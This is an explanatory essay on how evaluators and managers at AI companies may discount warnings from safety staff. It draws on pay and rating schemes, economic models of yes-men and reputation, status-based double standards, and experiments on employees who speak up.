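# How evaluators and managers discount dissenting or minority views of AI safety staff

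## What counts as discounting a view, and how safety staff are evaluated

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the developer of Claude), Google and Meta, have safety staff, both employees and contractors, who look for dangers in the companies' products. Some try to make a model do something harmful before a customer does. Others study whether models follow human intentions, write policy on what a product may do, or deal with abuse by users. The managers who receive their findings also decide, alone or with colleagues, their pay, promotion and continued employment. This raises the question of whether objections, and people from under-represented backgrounds, get less weight than they deserve.

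### Terms

An evaluator is anyone whose judgement affects a staff member's rating, pay, promotion, resources or job, or who decides whether to act on that person's warning. The AI industry also uses the word for outside bodies that test models, but "outside assessors" is clearer. Dissent means saying that one disagrees with a decision, plan or belief of one's managers or most of one's group.

Management researchers study a wider category called voice, which covers suggestions and concerns about work that employees raise without being asked. Promotive voice proposes improvements, while prohibitive voice warns of harm or asks for something to stop. Much of what safety staff have to say is prohibitive, but some of it isn't voice in the strict sense because the company requested it. For example, a tester's required report is not voice, but a recommendation she adds unasked to delay the launch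 is.

Discounting means giving a view less weight than its evidence warrants, because of who holds it or because it is unwelcome. Penalising means making the holder of a view worse off, for example by a lower rating, lost resources or dismissal. Either can happen without the other. A manager can ignore a warning and still promote its author for diligence. A company can also fix a fault an engineer reported and then leave her off the next project. Retaliation is penalising someone for raising a concern. A pretext is a reason given for a penalty in place of the real one.

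To discount a view is to give it less weight than its evidence warrants. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model will help users break into computer networks, and a tester brings her a result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds should go from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. She has discounted the result if she stays at 5% because she finds the tester tiresome. If she moves to 17% but launches anyway because she thinks delay would be worse, she has overruled the tester without discounting his result. An outsider would see the same launch in either case. The manager can also legitimately consider the tester's record. If half of his earlier results failed to replicate, this one should raise the odds by less than a factor of four, and a manager who moves less for that reason is reading the evidence correctly.

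A minority view is an opinion that few members of the deciding group hold, so safety staff who all agree with one another may still hold a minority view when executives make the decision. A minority background is membership of a demographic or professional group that is under-represented in the organisation. A lawyer or social scientist among machine-learning engineers therefore has a minority background, whatever her sex or ethnicity. A person can have one without the other. The only woman on a team may agree with everyone about a launch, and the only person to oppose it may be a senior engineer who resembles all his colleagues. When the only policy specialist in a meeting is also the only objector, nobody can tell from that meeting alone whether colleagues dismissed the objection because of its content or because of who raised it.

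### Where a view can lose weight

A warning and its author pass, roughly in this order, through eight points at which an evaluator can mark either of them down.

1. The team meeting, where a manager and colleagues first hear the concern. Often nobody writes it down, so a concern that dies here leaves no trace.
2. The launch decision. Executives weigh the concern against a release date and a competitor's plans, and they may know it only from someone else's summary.
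3. Publication review, in which the company decides whether a researcher may publish a finding, and in what words.
4. The performance rating, which usually starts with the direct manager.
5. Calibration, a meeting in which managers compare and adjust the ratings of their staff.
6. Promotion.
7. The allocation of budget and computing. Experiments on large models need a great many expensive chips, and a team that loses its share cannot easily produce the evidence for its next warning.
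8. Dismissal.

The evaluator is mainly judging a message at the first three points, but is judging a person or a team from the rating onwards. A view that was merely unwelcome when someone raised it can then lead to a penalty months later.

### Ratings, calibration and equity

Meta's performance review scheme for 2026, Checkpoint, has four ratings. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) uses internal documents that Business Insider obtained to report the share of staff Meta expects to receive each rating and the multiplier applied to their base bonus. The last column below uses an invented base bonus of $40,000.

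| Rating | Expected share of staff | Multiplier on base bonus | Bonus on a $40,000 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $80,000 |
| Excellent | 70% | 115% | $46,000 |
| Needs Improvement | around 7% | up to 50% | at most $20,000 |
| Not Meeting Expectations | around 3% | none | $0 |

A drop from the second rating to the third therefore costs an employee more than half the bonus. Meta's managers rate staff twice a year. According to the HR publication People Matters, the company pays a bonus after each round, bases equity grants on the average of the two ratings and decides salary increases at the end of the year. One bad half-year, whatever the reason, therefore also affects an employee's equity grant. The stigma of a low rating may matter as much as the money. Fortune (2023) reported that under an earlier Meta scale, workers generally took the second-lowest rating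 as a sign that it might be time to look for another job. Meta also changes what it rewards from year to year. It now plans to measure how much employees use AI tools, according to Heise's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*, which cites The Information.

Google says that since May 2022 it has rated staff once a year and promoted them twice a year. The five ratings run from "Not Enough Impact" to "Transformative Impact". Ryan wrote in RetailWire at the time that managers would now mainly decide promotions, which a group of managers and peers had decided before. An employee's prospects therefore depend more on the person she is most likely to have disagreed with. Victor's *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* reports that Google also asked managers to class 6% of employees as low performers, up from 2%, and that managers could use those ratings to withhold bonuses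 and stock. NDTV's *Google Revamps Salary Structure Incentivising Top Performers But There's A Catch* reports that in 2025 Google moved money towards its top performers and paid for this with slightly smaller bonuses and equity for "Significant Impact" and "Moderate Impact". Most employees are rated "Significant Impact". Expected shares like the 6% oblige managers to give somebody a low rating, and a recent disagreement with an employee may make them more likely to choose her.

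Calibration, in which leaders adjust managers' ratings, is the least visible step. GitLab, a software company that does not develop frontier AI models, publishes much of its internal handbook, and its *Talent Assessment* gives a timetable for 2026. Employees assessed themselves from 12 to 23 January, managers rated them in the last week of that month, and leaders held calibration sessions through most of February. Managers submitted the final ratings on 13 March, the pay review followed the same month, and staff were due to hear the result towards the end of April.

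According to a second-hand account from Taro, a career-advice community, Google engineers of the same level go through calibration together. An engineer's direct manager sits on the committee and summarises her peers' written feedback, which the other members do not read. If she spent the year opposing his plan, the committee relies on him to report what her colleagues thought of her. Calibration can also help her, since managers from other teams may notice that he has rated her oddly low.

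Equity raises the stakes of how safety staff are evaluated. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. A few very large packages pull up that mean, so the typical employee probably receives much less. Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* reports that the same analysis put stock pay at 46% of OpenAI's projected revenue for that year, compared with about 6% at the average technology company before going public. Senior safety posts also come with equity. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a role concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus stock.

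Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's compensation cost was $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* estimates that nearly two-thirds of the total was stock-based. These figures are accounting expenses, including payroll taxes, not take-home pay. The stock-based share is probably too low, because Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on conditions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that the company would not begin to count these units as an expense until the quarter in which it completed its stock-market listing. Most of them require four years of service.

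Employees who leave before their stock vests ordinarily forfeit it. An employee one year into a four-year grant who expects a dispute over a launch can therefore see that she risks losing several years of stock pay, even if no manager threatens her. Her stock also gives her an interest in the company's valuation, which a serious public warning might lower, and her evaluators have the same interest.

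### Why safety work is hard to rate

Google's rating scale measures impact, and Meta's new scheme puts output ahead of effort. An engineer who ships a feature can point to it, but safety work often results in a delayed launch, which is visible, or in a harm that did not happen, which is not.

Suppose, for illustration, that two launches in a hundred lead to serious harm without a safety review, and one in a hundred with it. The review halves the risk, but an evaluator would see a harmless launch 98 times in 100 without it and 99 times in 100 with it. The evaluator would need about 2,300 launches of each kind to tell those rates apart with the usual statistical confidence (5% significance and 80% power). A manager filling in a rating form has perhaps three or four.

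A related problem arises when evaluators judge warnings by outcomes. If a tester correctly estimates a 10% chance of serious failure, nothing will happen nine times in ten, and the evaluator will record those nine warnings as false alarms. If the company instead listens, delays the launch and repairs the fault, nothing happens either, and the tester's record shows that she caused a delay.

Evaluators can count faults found, tests run, papers published and tools that other teams adopt. Counting these favours someone who found twenty small faults over someone who spent half a year on one large danger. The difficulty of measuring prevented harm also protects bad work, because a reviewer who delays launches for no good reason can also point to disasters that didn't happen. A low rating for a member of the safety staff is therefore weak evidence of discounting on its own.

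A focus on revenue and short planning horizons makes it even harder to compare safety work with other work. In December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months instead of two years, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin (2026) relays in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman left room for some long-term bets. His memo was about choosing projects, not rating people, and Constantin doesn't report that it mentioned safety. But if managers applied that test to a safety research proposal, much of the benefit would come after the six months or never appear as revenue.

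### The problem of proof

The definition of discounting includes two causes, who speaks and how unwelcome the message is, so a test has to vary one and hold everything else constant. To test whether the speaker matters, researchers can give evaluators the same message from different people. To test whether unwelcomeness matters, they can give evaluators equally good evidence for launching and for waiting, and check whether the evaluators hold the evidence for waiting to a higher standard. Ordinary office life doesn't provide either comparison, because people say different things at different times, with data of varying quality.

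The equivalent for penalties is a comparator, an employee in the same position who did the same thing but did not object. For example, an engineer opposes a launch in March, and in June the company dismisses her for sending an internal document to an outside researcher, which she did. The company may be enforcing its rule or using it as a pretext, and her file alone isn't enough to tell which. It helps to compare her with an engineer at her level who sent out the same sort of document but had never opposed anything. If the company only reprimanded him, her objection probably mattered, but if it dismissed him too, the rule is enough to explain her dismissal.

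Such a person is often hard to find, because safety teams are small, nobody else may have done quite the same thing, and the employer holds the records. Scrutiny can also be selective. If managers search only objectors' messages, other people's breaches never come to light, and the records will accurately show that the company dismissed everyone it caught. The breach and the dissent are also sometimes hard to separate, because the rule governs whom staff may talk to about safety. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October 2026 raises several of these difficulties, since the three allege a pretext and the company cites mishandled information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

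In nearly every real dispute, the manager who rejected the warning may have been right, given what she knew at the time and even in hindsight. It is also possible that the dissenter was sincere and correct about the danger, but broke a rule that the company would have dismissed anyone for breaking.

Each kind of evidence avoids some of these obstacles but faces others. Formal models can show why, under certain assumptions, even a fair-minded evaluator might mark down objections, but not how often this happens. Experimenters can hold a message constant and change the speaker, though their participants seldom have a launch or a career at stake. Group experiments add discussion, often using a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the best choice only if they share facts that each alone holds. Personnel and whistleblower records follow real careers, mostly in other fields, and tend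 to miss people who kept quiet. Surveys and interviews gather evidence directly from people at AI companies, but only from those who choose to respond. Contracts show what a company could do to someone who speaks up, but not whether it ever did. Disputes at AI companies over publications, dismissals and launches provide the most detail but usually lack a comparison case. Trials of remedies can help identify causes. If managers start to hear warnings once objectors have protection, fear was probably one reason people had withheld them.

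## Models of why evaluators mark down dissent

Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why people who object are judged less favorably, and most apply even when the manager doesn't dislike criticism. They studied car factories, government advisers and student volunteers, not AI companies, so the AI examples and numbers below are only illustrative.

### Paying for agreement

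Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a company that wants an employee to work hard at finding something out. The company cannot see how hard she works, and it can compare her report only with her manager's opinion. It therefore has a reason to reward agreement, because a careful employee and a competent manager are both likely to be right and so tend to agree. But if she has some idea of what her manager thinks, she can also reach agreement by shading her report towards his view.

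Suppose a researcher investigates whether a new AI system is unsafe, and the prior probability that it is unsafe is 50%. Her finding is right 80% of the time, her manager's own impression is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Manager right | Manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher right | 56% | 24% |
| Researcher wrong | 14% | 6% |

They differ in 38% of cases (24% plus 14%), and she is right in 24 of those 38, or 63%. The company does best by following her whenever they disagree, which makes it right 80% of the time.

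Now suppose her pay depends on agreeing with the manager. If she doesn't know his view, she should report honestly, because he will agree with an honest report 62% of the time. If she guessed without investigating, she would match him only half the time, so the payment also gives her a reason to investigate. But if she knows his view, she can agree with him every time without running any tests. Her report then carries no information, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the same as if the manager had decided alone. If she isn't certain of his view but can guess it correctly more than 62% of the time from his remarks in meetings, she earns more by following that guess than by following her own finding when the two conflict.

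This problem is worse when dangers are rare. If only 5% of systems are unsafe and her test indicates a danger, there is about a 17% chance that the danger is real and only about a 37% chance that the manager also has an impression of danger. A researcher who wants her report to match his impression will therefore say the system is safe, even if she has no idea what he thinks.

A manager in this position can also be acting in good faith when he marks down an objector. Suppose half of all researchers are careful and the other half guess. The careful ones disagree with him in 38% of cases and the guessers in 50%, so after one disagreement he should lower his estimate of the chance that this researcher is careful from 50% to 43%. But if he believes his own impressions are right 95% of the time, he will lower it to 32%, and the extra drop comes entirely from his overconfidence.

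None of this depends on which way the manager leans. Under an alarmed manager, the same researcher would exaggerate dangers.

Prendergast concludes that a company may do better not to tie pay to performance, because its staff then stay honest, and that the pressure to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, add that monitoring supervisors' decisions can also create yes men. They expect companies to respond by making pay less sensitive to performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules. Meta does the opposite, with bonus multipliers that run from nothing to 200%. Calibration might also make managers conform, if they would rather give the rating their colleagues expect than defend an unusual one in front of them.

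Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a company has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the employee both does the work and reports truthfully. If they are right, badly designed pay produces yes men. An ordinary annual rating with four or five grades seems too blunt to work as such a contract, so employees whose pay depends on one can take little reassurance from this result.

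How far these models apply to safety staff depends on whether the staff can demonstrate what they report. A tester who says she can make a system reveal passwords can do it again in front of her manager, so he doesn't have to judge her report by whether he already agreed with it. A researcher who says that a system will behave badly once millions of people use it can't demonstrate this in advance.

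### The habitual objector

A manager may also give an objection little weight because the person raising it objects to nearly everything. Whether the manager is right depends on how often that person objects to safe launches.

Suppose 5% of launches are dangerous, so 1,000 launches include 50 dangerous ones. One tester flags 90% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones, giving 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. Her objection raises the chance that a launch is dangerous from 5% to 32% (45 out of 140). Another tester also flags 90% of the dangerous launches but flags 60% of the safe ones, giving 45 correct warnings and 570 false alarms. Her objection raises the chance only to 7% (45 out of 615). Both testers catch the same share of dangerous launches, but the manager should give much less weight to a warning from the one who objects more often.

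Even so, the manager shouldn't ignore her. If a missed danger is 15 times as bad as a needless delay, delaying is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 16, or about 6%. Her objection raises the chance from just below that threshold to just above it, so it should still stop the launch. A manager who has stopped listening to her also won't notice when she raises no objection, which lowers the chance of danger to about 1.3%.

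The manager rarely knows a tester's false-alarm rate directly, because he seldom learns which of the launches she objected to would have gone wrong, but he can count her objections. If she flags 62% of launches when 5% are dangerous, most of her objections must be false alarms. But she and the manager may disagree about the 5% figure itself. If half of all launches were dangerous, the same tester's objection would raise the chance that a launch is dangerous from 50% to 60%, and most of her warnings would be correct. The count can also mislead him if the company gives its best tester the riskiest launches. If 30% of her launches were dangerous, the accurate tester would flag 34% of them instead of 14%, without being any less accurate.

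Discounting in the sense used here begins when the manager assumes a false-alarm rate instead of learning it. If he believes safety people always object, and so applies the 60% rate to a tester whose real rate is 10%, he treats a 32% chance of disaster as a 7% chance. He makes the same mistake if he guesses her rate from her sex, or from her being a lawyer among engineers. Even if he has measured the rate for her team, her own record is better evidence once she has one.

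### Advisers who fear looking biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models what an honest adviser will do if she knows that her manager might think she is biased. A decision maker faces a question with two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and his adviser has evidence that is usually right. She may be honest and want exactly what he wants, or biased and want to push him toward one particular answer whatever the evidence. He cannot tell which. After she advises him and he decides, he learns the right answer, revises his opinion of her, and consults her again on a new question. At an AI company, the biased adviser would be a tester who wants to delay every launch.

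Morris solves the model backwards. In the last round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so the honest adviser reports what she saw and the biased one always warns. If λ is the manager's estimate of the chance that she is honest, and γ is how often her evidence is right, a warning should leave him believing in the danger with probability

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

If a manager thinks a problem is 50% likely and an adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time, a warning from an adviser he fully trusts raises his estimate to 80%. The same warning raises it to only 60% if he thinks there is a 50% chance that she is honest, and to 53% if he thinks there is a 20% chance. Even an adviser who cares nothing about status or pay therefore has reason to want a good reputation, because it makes people more likely to believe her next warning.

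In the earlier round, if advice carries any information, the biased adviser must warn more often than the honest one. Otherwise warning would not hurt her reputation, and she would warn every time. So any warning is some evidence of bias. Suppose the manager initially puts the chance that the adviser is honest at 50%, and a biased adviser warns half the time when her evidence points to safety. When the danger is real, an honest adviser warns in 80% of cases and a biased one in 90%. A warning that proves right therefore lowers the manager's estimate to 80/170, or 47%.

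| What the adviser did | Manager's estimate that she is honest (50% beforehand) |
|---|---|
| Said it was safe, rightly or wrongly | 67% |
| Warned, and the danger was real | 47% |
| Warned, and there was no danger | 25% |

An adviser who wrongly says a launch is safe ends up with a better reputation than one who correctly warns of a disaster, even though the manager makes no mistake in reasoning.

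The honest adviser therefore has a reason to keep a true warning to herself, so that people will believe her later. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys no information in the present one. As honest advisers warn less, a warning becomes stronger evidence of bias, so biased advisers also stop warning. Both kinds of adviser then give the same advice whatever they know, and the manager learns nothing about the danger or the adviser.

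With the figures above and Morris's measure of how bad a wrong decision is, an adviser who cares only about good decisions will still report honestly unless the next decision matters more than about 27 times as much as this one. That is a large difference, but a tester might face it if she could let a minor feature pass to keep her credibility for a far more dangerous system due next year. Staff also care about their pay and promotion, which Morris leaves out of his main case. He notes that his results for the earlier round hold whatever the reason an adviser values her reputation, so career worries could silence her even when the next decision matters much less than that.

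In Morris's model, when a manager keeps track of advisers' reputations, biased advisers exaggerate less and the manager gradually learns whom to trust. These gains may or may not outweigh the lost warnings, so Morris does not conclude that managers should stop thinking about their advisers' motives.

The result also depends on assumptions that may fail at an AI company. Morris assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans. If the manager suspects some testers of wanting to stop every launch and others of wanting to approve every launch, neither answer is suspicious, and testers can still give honest advice. With more than two possible answers, Morris expects advisers to move towards the middle ones instead. He also assumes that the adviser cannot prove what she saw. If she could, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. The model therefore fits expert judgement better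 than a test that anybody can rerun. It also leaves out people who simply dislike lying, who are probably fairly common in safety work.

Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extend the model and find that the opposite happens in some circumstances, with an unbiased expert deliberately taking the unpopular position for the sake of her reputation. A plausible reason is that colleagues may come to suspect that a person who always says the acceptable thing is saying it for effect. Some loud objections at AI companies could also be made for the sake of reputation, which makes it harder to test Morris's account by counting how many people speak up.

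In one of Morris's examples, the evaluator is a supervisor who advises a personnel officer on how to divide a salary budget between a man and a woman. The officer suspects that the supervisor may be sexist. An honest supervisor who thinks the man did better then has a reason to say otherwise to avoid looking biased, which favours the woman.

### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies of companies' attempts to improve how they work, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulations of what they found.

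In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on both the hours people work and the quality of the process they work with. Maintenance and training improve the process only after a delay, but they take hours away from production immediately. A manager who is behind schedule can therefore skip maintenance and see output rise at once. The process decays slowly, output falls months later, and by then the manager needs another quick gain. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

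Managers find it hard to discover that they are wrong about their staff, because the short-term evidence is misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a manager thinks that his staff are slacking and puts pressure on them. Output rises by the equivalent of six hours of work per person per week. Only two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and the other four come from time staff had been spending on improvement. He cannot see the difference, so he thinks the pressure was three times as effective as it was and becomes more convinced that laziness was the problem.

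Over time this also affects who gets promoted. Companies reward people who rescue troubled projects, and those people rise to senior posts, where they tend to favour others like themselves. Staff learn to hide faults. At one firm the engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because each concealed known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come to light first.

Repenning and Sterman studied process improvement, but their work extends easily to warnings. The accurate tester from the earlier example flags 140 launches in 1,000, 45 of them correctly, and misses 5 dangerous ones. The table compares a company that ignores all her warnings with one that delays every launch she flags and repairs whatever is wrong.

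| What her evaluator can see | Company ignores her | Company heeds her |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that harm later confirmed | 45 | 0 |
| Warnings with no harm afterwards | 95 | 140 |
| Harmful launches she failed to flag | 5 | 5 |

At the company that listens to her, she has prevented 45 disasters, but her visible record consists of 140 delays and five disasters she missed.

This overstates the problem in one respect. Engineers who use the delay to look for the fault will often find it, which confirms the warning without anyone getting hurt. That works for a hole in the code, but much less well for a warning that a chatbot might harm one user in a million, which no inspection before launch would settle. Evaluators also sometimes see a near miss, and how they rate the people involved is a question for experiments.

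Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model an employee who runs a project and privately learns how likely it is to succeed. Her employer can get this information at no extra cost only if it will not act on it in any way that affects the result. Once the employer steps in, the result no longer shows clearly how hard she worked, so pay based on results motivates her less. The employer therefore has to pay more for an early warning if it intends to act on it. Because the employee is reporting on her own project, the model fits an engineer who admits a fault in a system she built better than it fits a tester who finds one in someone else's.

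### Double standards for competence

Who the objector is matters more in status characteristics theory, which sociologists developed from experiments on small groups, than in the models above. According to the theory, people who work together on a task quickly form expectations of one another's ability, based partly on characteristics that carry prestige in the wider society, such as sex, ethnicity or class, even when these have no bearing on the task. The group gives members it expects more of more chances to speak, and accepts more of their suggestions.

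The sociologist Martha Foschi added the idea of a double standard, in which evaluators demand more evidence of ability from a person of lower status than from one of higher status. An evaluator may agree that two people performed equally well but conclude that only the higher-status person has proved competent.

A small difference in the standard a manager applies to two testers can have a large effect. Suppose each tester reports six findings in a year, and each finding has a 60% chance of being confirmed by colleagues. If the manager accepts one tester as reliable after four confirmed findings, that tester has a 54% chance of meeting the standard within the year. If the manager requires five from the other tester, the chance falls to 23%. The manager might sincerely describe both requirements as high standards.

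In experiments published in 1996, Foschi found that participants set a stricter standard of competence for women than for men, and that the gap was larger when they set it for a partner than for themselves. The gap appeared when participants had little accountability for their assessments, but was no longer significant when she made them more accountable. Given Prendergast and Topel's warning about monitoring supervisors, however, a company that made managers justify their ratings might get both fairer treatment of women and more conformity.

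Foschi, Ndobo and Faure (2019), in *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence*, found that the wording of the question matters too. Participants often did not apply a double standard when asked specifically about competence, but were more likely to apply one when asked a broader question, such as whether a person was suitable. Many of the questions evaluators ask about safety staff are broad. Asking a manager to rate a tester's "impact" or decide whether she is ready for promotion leaves more room for a double standard than asking whether her last ten results replicated.

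Because the theory concerns the person rather than the objection, it gives no reason to expect that a senior male engineer will suffer for opposing a launch. It implies that a woman's advice would carry less weight than a man's whether she recommended going ahead or waiting. Evaluators sometimes also apply reverse double standards, asking less of a lower-status person than of others. The gap could therefore run in either direction, and the theory alone does not predict its size in a particular company.

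### Telling the models apart

All five accounts can explain a single low rating after an objection, and more than one may apply in the same office. Their predictions differ when circumstances change. For instance, a warning that proves right never hurts its author's record in the simple calculation about false alarms, but it does hurt her reputation in Morris's model.

| Explanation | Distinctive sign | What should weaken the effect |
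|---|---|---|
| Paying for agreement (Prendergast) | Staff move towards the manager's view whichever way he leans, including towards alarm | Staff report before they know his view, or the company can check the answer |
| The habitual objector | The same objection counts for less from someone with many false alarms or, if the manager is biased, from someone whose group he expects to raise them | The manager learns that person's own record |
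| Fear of looking biased (Morris) | Warnings cost reputation even when they prove right, and honest staff hold back most on minor decisions | The adviser can prove what she saw, or managers suspect bias in both directions |
| No credit for prevention (Repenning and Sterman) | People whose ignored warnings came true get more credit than people whose warnings the company heeded | Engineers find the fault during the delay |
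| Double standards (Foschi) | Two people with the same record get different verdicts on their competence, whether they objected or not | Evaluators must account for their judgements and answer specific questions |

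## Experiments on how people who object are rated

In some experiments, evaluators rate an employee who either attacks a plan or defends it. In others, they rate the same words presented under different names or faces. With enough evaluators randomly assigned to each version, a gap in the ratings can be attributed to what the researchers changed.

Psychologists usually express the gap between two groups' average ratings in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings are spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the gap is 0.5, a random member of the higher-rated group outscores a random member of the lower-rated group about 64% of the time, so the two groups still overlap a lot.

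### Attacking a plan or defending it

The management researcher Ethan Burris distinguishes challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. This distinction differs from the one between promotive and prohibitive voice. A tester who proposes a better way to run tests is both promotive and challenging. A tester who objects when executives want to drop an existing safety check is prohibitive, but she is also defending current practice, so Burris's results may not apply to her.

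*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) reports a field study of restaurants and two experiments, all described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. In the first experiment, 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer than the supporter, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas.

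If Burris split the 45 people evenly between two versions, a gap had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Any significant result from a sample this small therefore looks fairly large, even if the true effect is modest.

The second experiment used 51 teams of four undergraduates, who chose a supply strategy for a small chain of bookshops. According to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), everyone received facts that favoured one approach, but one member also had facts showing that a different approach would work better, and Burris told that member to make their views known. Coders counted each member's statements for and against the plan favoured by the shared facts. The more a member challenged that plan, the lower the leader rated the member's performance and the less valuable the leader found the comments.

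The objectors in this experiment were right, but their leaders didn't know that. A leader who had seen only the common facts had some reason to doubt a person who kept disagreeing, just as the manager in Prendergast's model can reasonably lower his opinion of a researcher after a disagreement. Burris also had half of the informed members introduced as experts. Leaders valued the experts' comments more, but each extra challenge hurt an expert's rating as much as anyone else's. If leaders had only been judging competence, they should have penalized experts less, because an expert who disagrees is less likely to be confused. The low loyalty ratings in the first experiment also suggest that doubt about competence wasn't the only cause of the penalty.

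A weakness of the bookshop experiment is that Burris randomly assigned who had the extra facts, but not how often they challenged the plan. Members who persuaded the leader early had no reason to keep arguing, so a high number of challenges may partly reflect that the leader had already rejected the idea. Members who argued badly may also have argued longer. The number of experiments is also unclear. The University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) described an earlier working paper as containing three experiments, but the published article has two. Perhaps one was dropped, or perhaps the university's writer counted the field study as an experiment.

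NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) reports similar results from a field study and an experiment on empowerment, meaning how much freedom and responsibility a leader gives an employee. According to AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*, researchers in the experiment gave each participant one of six descriptions of an employee. The descriptions varied in how challenging or supportive the employee was and how much the employee helped the leader personally. Participants were less willing to empower challengers, whom they saw as a threat, and more willing to empower supporters, whom they saw as sharing their goals. In an AI company, a manager who reacted this way might keep a tester's pay unchanged but stop letting her choose what to test.

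The researchers also expected that employees who did favours for the leader would seem less threatening when they challenged him. They report that the results "mostly" supported their predictions. If the effect is real, it is a problem for a company that values warnings, because how well a manager receives a warning depends partly on whether the employee giving it has done the manager favours, such as covering meetings.

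### Who the manager is

Scenario experiments use strangers, so they can't show what happens between a manager and an employee who have worked together for years. To include real relationships, researchers at the University of Notre Dame wrote messages and presented them to leaders as coming from two of their own employees. Each leader divided 100 points between the messages to show how interested they were in each. According to the university's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, leaders were often unreceptive to concerns from employees they were close to.

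That is hard to reconcile with the idea that helpfulness protects a challenger. Managers may expect agreement from people they are close to, and so be more bothered when those people raise a concern. A good relationship with a manager doesn't seem to guarantee that the manager will listen. The managers also described themselves flatteringly. Only about a third said they preferred positively framed messages, and half said they took the employee's strengths and weaknesses into account instead. Hurst, one of the researchers, told the University of Notre Dame that managers seemed unaware of the pattern. An AI executive who says he welcomes criticism may therefore be sincere and still give it less weight than he thinks.

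In a field study reported in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014), managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less capable in a managerial role. Those participants asked for less input, gave harsher ratings to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to carry out the employee's idea. The researchers attributed this to ego defensiveness, meaning that the participants were protecting their self-image.

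This design is especially useful for identifying discounting, because the employee and the suggestion are the same in both conditions. The participants' doubts about themselves have no bearing on whether the suggestion is good. These participants deferred less, although a manager with little experience of the field might sensibly defer to a specialist more than usual. It would be reasonable to look for the same reaction at AI companies, where a newly promoted manager may supervise researchers who know much more about how a model could fail, but nobody in these experiments was in quite that position.

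Iowa State University (2021) followed MBA students who worked in a series of assigned teams and rated one another. Students who challenged a lot gained a reputation for high-quality work, but when students could form their own teams, they preferred people who often gave support. This wasn't an experiment, since nobody assigned students to challenge, but it suggests that people can think highly of a critic's ability and still dislike working with her. The raters were fellow students with no authority to defend, which may be why they rated competence more generously than Burris's leaders did.

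At a company where peers write feedback and managers decide ratings, an employee who objects might therefore be praised for her judgement even though no team wants her. She would look like a strong performer in her reviews until the next reorganisation.

### Ignored risks that come to nothing

In a related experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2008, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*) tested how evaluators treat a person who ignores a problem rather than raising it. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that organisations learn little from near misses because managers evaluate them as successes and then feel safer.

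Participants read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who was short of time and skipped both an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by colleagues. In one version, the mission succeeded without problems. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems, and the one who lost the spacecraft lower.

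Evaluators judging the decision should have rated the lucky and unlucky managers equally, because both managers made the same decisions about the same flaw and only the position of the sun differed. They should also have rated the lucky manager below the successful one, because the problem after launch had revealed that the flaw he chose not to investigate was real. They did not count this additional evidence against him.

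In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on failures and gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. They distinguish the statistical risk a person can calculate from the risk the person feels. Reading about the near misses lowered felt risk, and people then took more chances. Similarly, if a company launches a system over someone's objection and no visible harm follows, executives could become more comfortable with the next launch.

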